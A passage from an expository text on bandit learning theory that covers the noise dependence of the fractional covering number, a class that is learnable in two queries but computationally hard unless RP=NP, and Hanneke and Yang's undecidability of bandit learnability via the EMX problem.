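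The theorem does not apply to the fractional covering number because its value depends on the highest reward over all actions, which cannot be determined from a finite set of points. However, the fractional covering number characterises learnability only when there is noise. In the button example, M is about 1,000, although one query is enough without noise. Whether a guarantee extends to an infinite class can therefore depend on the noise model, and a proof for exact rewards does not guarantee the same result for noisy ones.

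### Two queries, but no fast algorithm

A class may be easy to learn in the number of rounds and still have no practical algorithm. Brukhim and colleagues built such a class from logical formulas with n yes-or-no variables. There are three kinds of action:

- A special action, whose reward encodes a formula.
- One action for each of the 2ⁿ ways to set the variables. If the formula has a solution, the reward at its first solution encodes a secret number between 1 and 2ⁿ. All other settings earn 0.
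- One action for each possible secret number. The right one earns 1 and the others 0.

For every formula, the class also contains functions where only the special action has nonzero reward. A learner with unlimited computing time takes the special action, reads the formula, and tries all settings to find its first solution. It then takes the action corresponding to that solution and reads the secret number, so it identifies the best action with two queries.

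A fast learner would have to solve the formula or guess one of 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10³⁰ when n = 100. Suppose a fast learner exists. We can then use it to test whether a formula has a solution. We answer its query to the special action with the code for the formula and all its other queries with 0. If the learner ever tries a setting that solves the formula, we stop and answer yes. Otherwise, we answer no when it finishes. This test never answers yes when the formula has no solution. If the formula does have one, our answers match the real ones until the learner tries a solution or guesses the secret number, so a learner that usually succeeds must try a solution at least half the time. This would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem, so RP would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

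For this class, fitting a function to past data, predicting online with a bounded total error, and finding the best action of a *known* function each take about n² time. An efficient regression oracle therefore does not guarantee an efficient bandit algorithm. This is consistent with SquareCB, whose running time is proportional to the number of actions, here 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. It remains fast when the learner can list the actions. When the action set is very large, extending a guarantee requires a structural assumption that makes the search for informative actions fast, such as linearity in a known embedding.

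The problem remains hard when rewards are noisy instead of exact. With noise of variance 1, learning a similar class takes about n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it unless RP = NP.

### Classes whose learnability the axioms do not settle

For some reward classes, the existence of a learner can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, by Hanneke and Yang, defines such a class of reward functions on the real numbers. The class is learnable under one set of additional axioms and unlearnable under another, and both sets are consistent with ZFC.

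Their proof starts from an earlier result about a problem called EMX, in which a learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution P and has to pick, from a given family of sets, one whose probability is nearly the largest. In 2019, Ben-David and others showed that for a certain family, whether a learner exists depends on how large the set of real numbers is compared with other infinite sets, which ZFC leaves open. Hanneke and Yang translate this into a bandit problem. For each P they define reward functions with two groups of actions. In the first group, each action stands for a set, and its reward rises with the probability of that set. In the second, the reward of a randomly chosen action acts as a random sample from P. A learner for either problem can then be converted into a learner for the other.

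Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, suggested that the EMX problem may be "not so undecidable after all". If Hart is right, this would also affect the bandit class, since Hanneke and Yang's result relies on the EMX result.

Hanneke and Yang's theorem covers rewards without noise, and its proof relies on the absence of noise, so it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' criterion for noisy bandits. Hanneke and Yang also give a complete characterisation for noiseless rewards that are always 0 or 1, where a single reward cannot encode the location of the best action. The theorem's conclusion also holds for regret instead of query counts, because they prove that a noiseless class is learnable with finitely many queries if and only if some algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T.

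Finding the best action and keeping regret low can still require different algorithms. Brukhim and colleagues construct classes with unit noise in which finding the best action takes on the order of d queries, and any learner that reliably finds it within its T rounds has regret of at least d/128 on some function. A different algorithm has regret of order √T on the same classes, which is much smaller when T is comparable to d. A rate proved for identifying the best action in a finite class therefore need not hold for regret, even where both problems are learnable.
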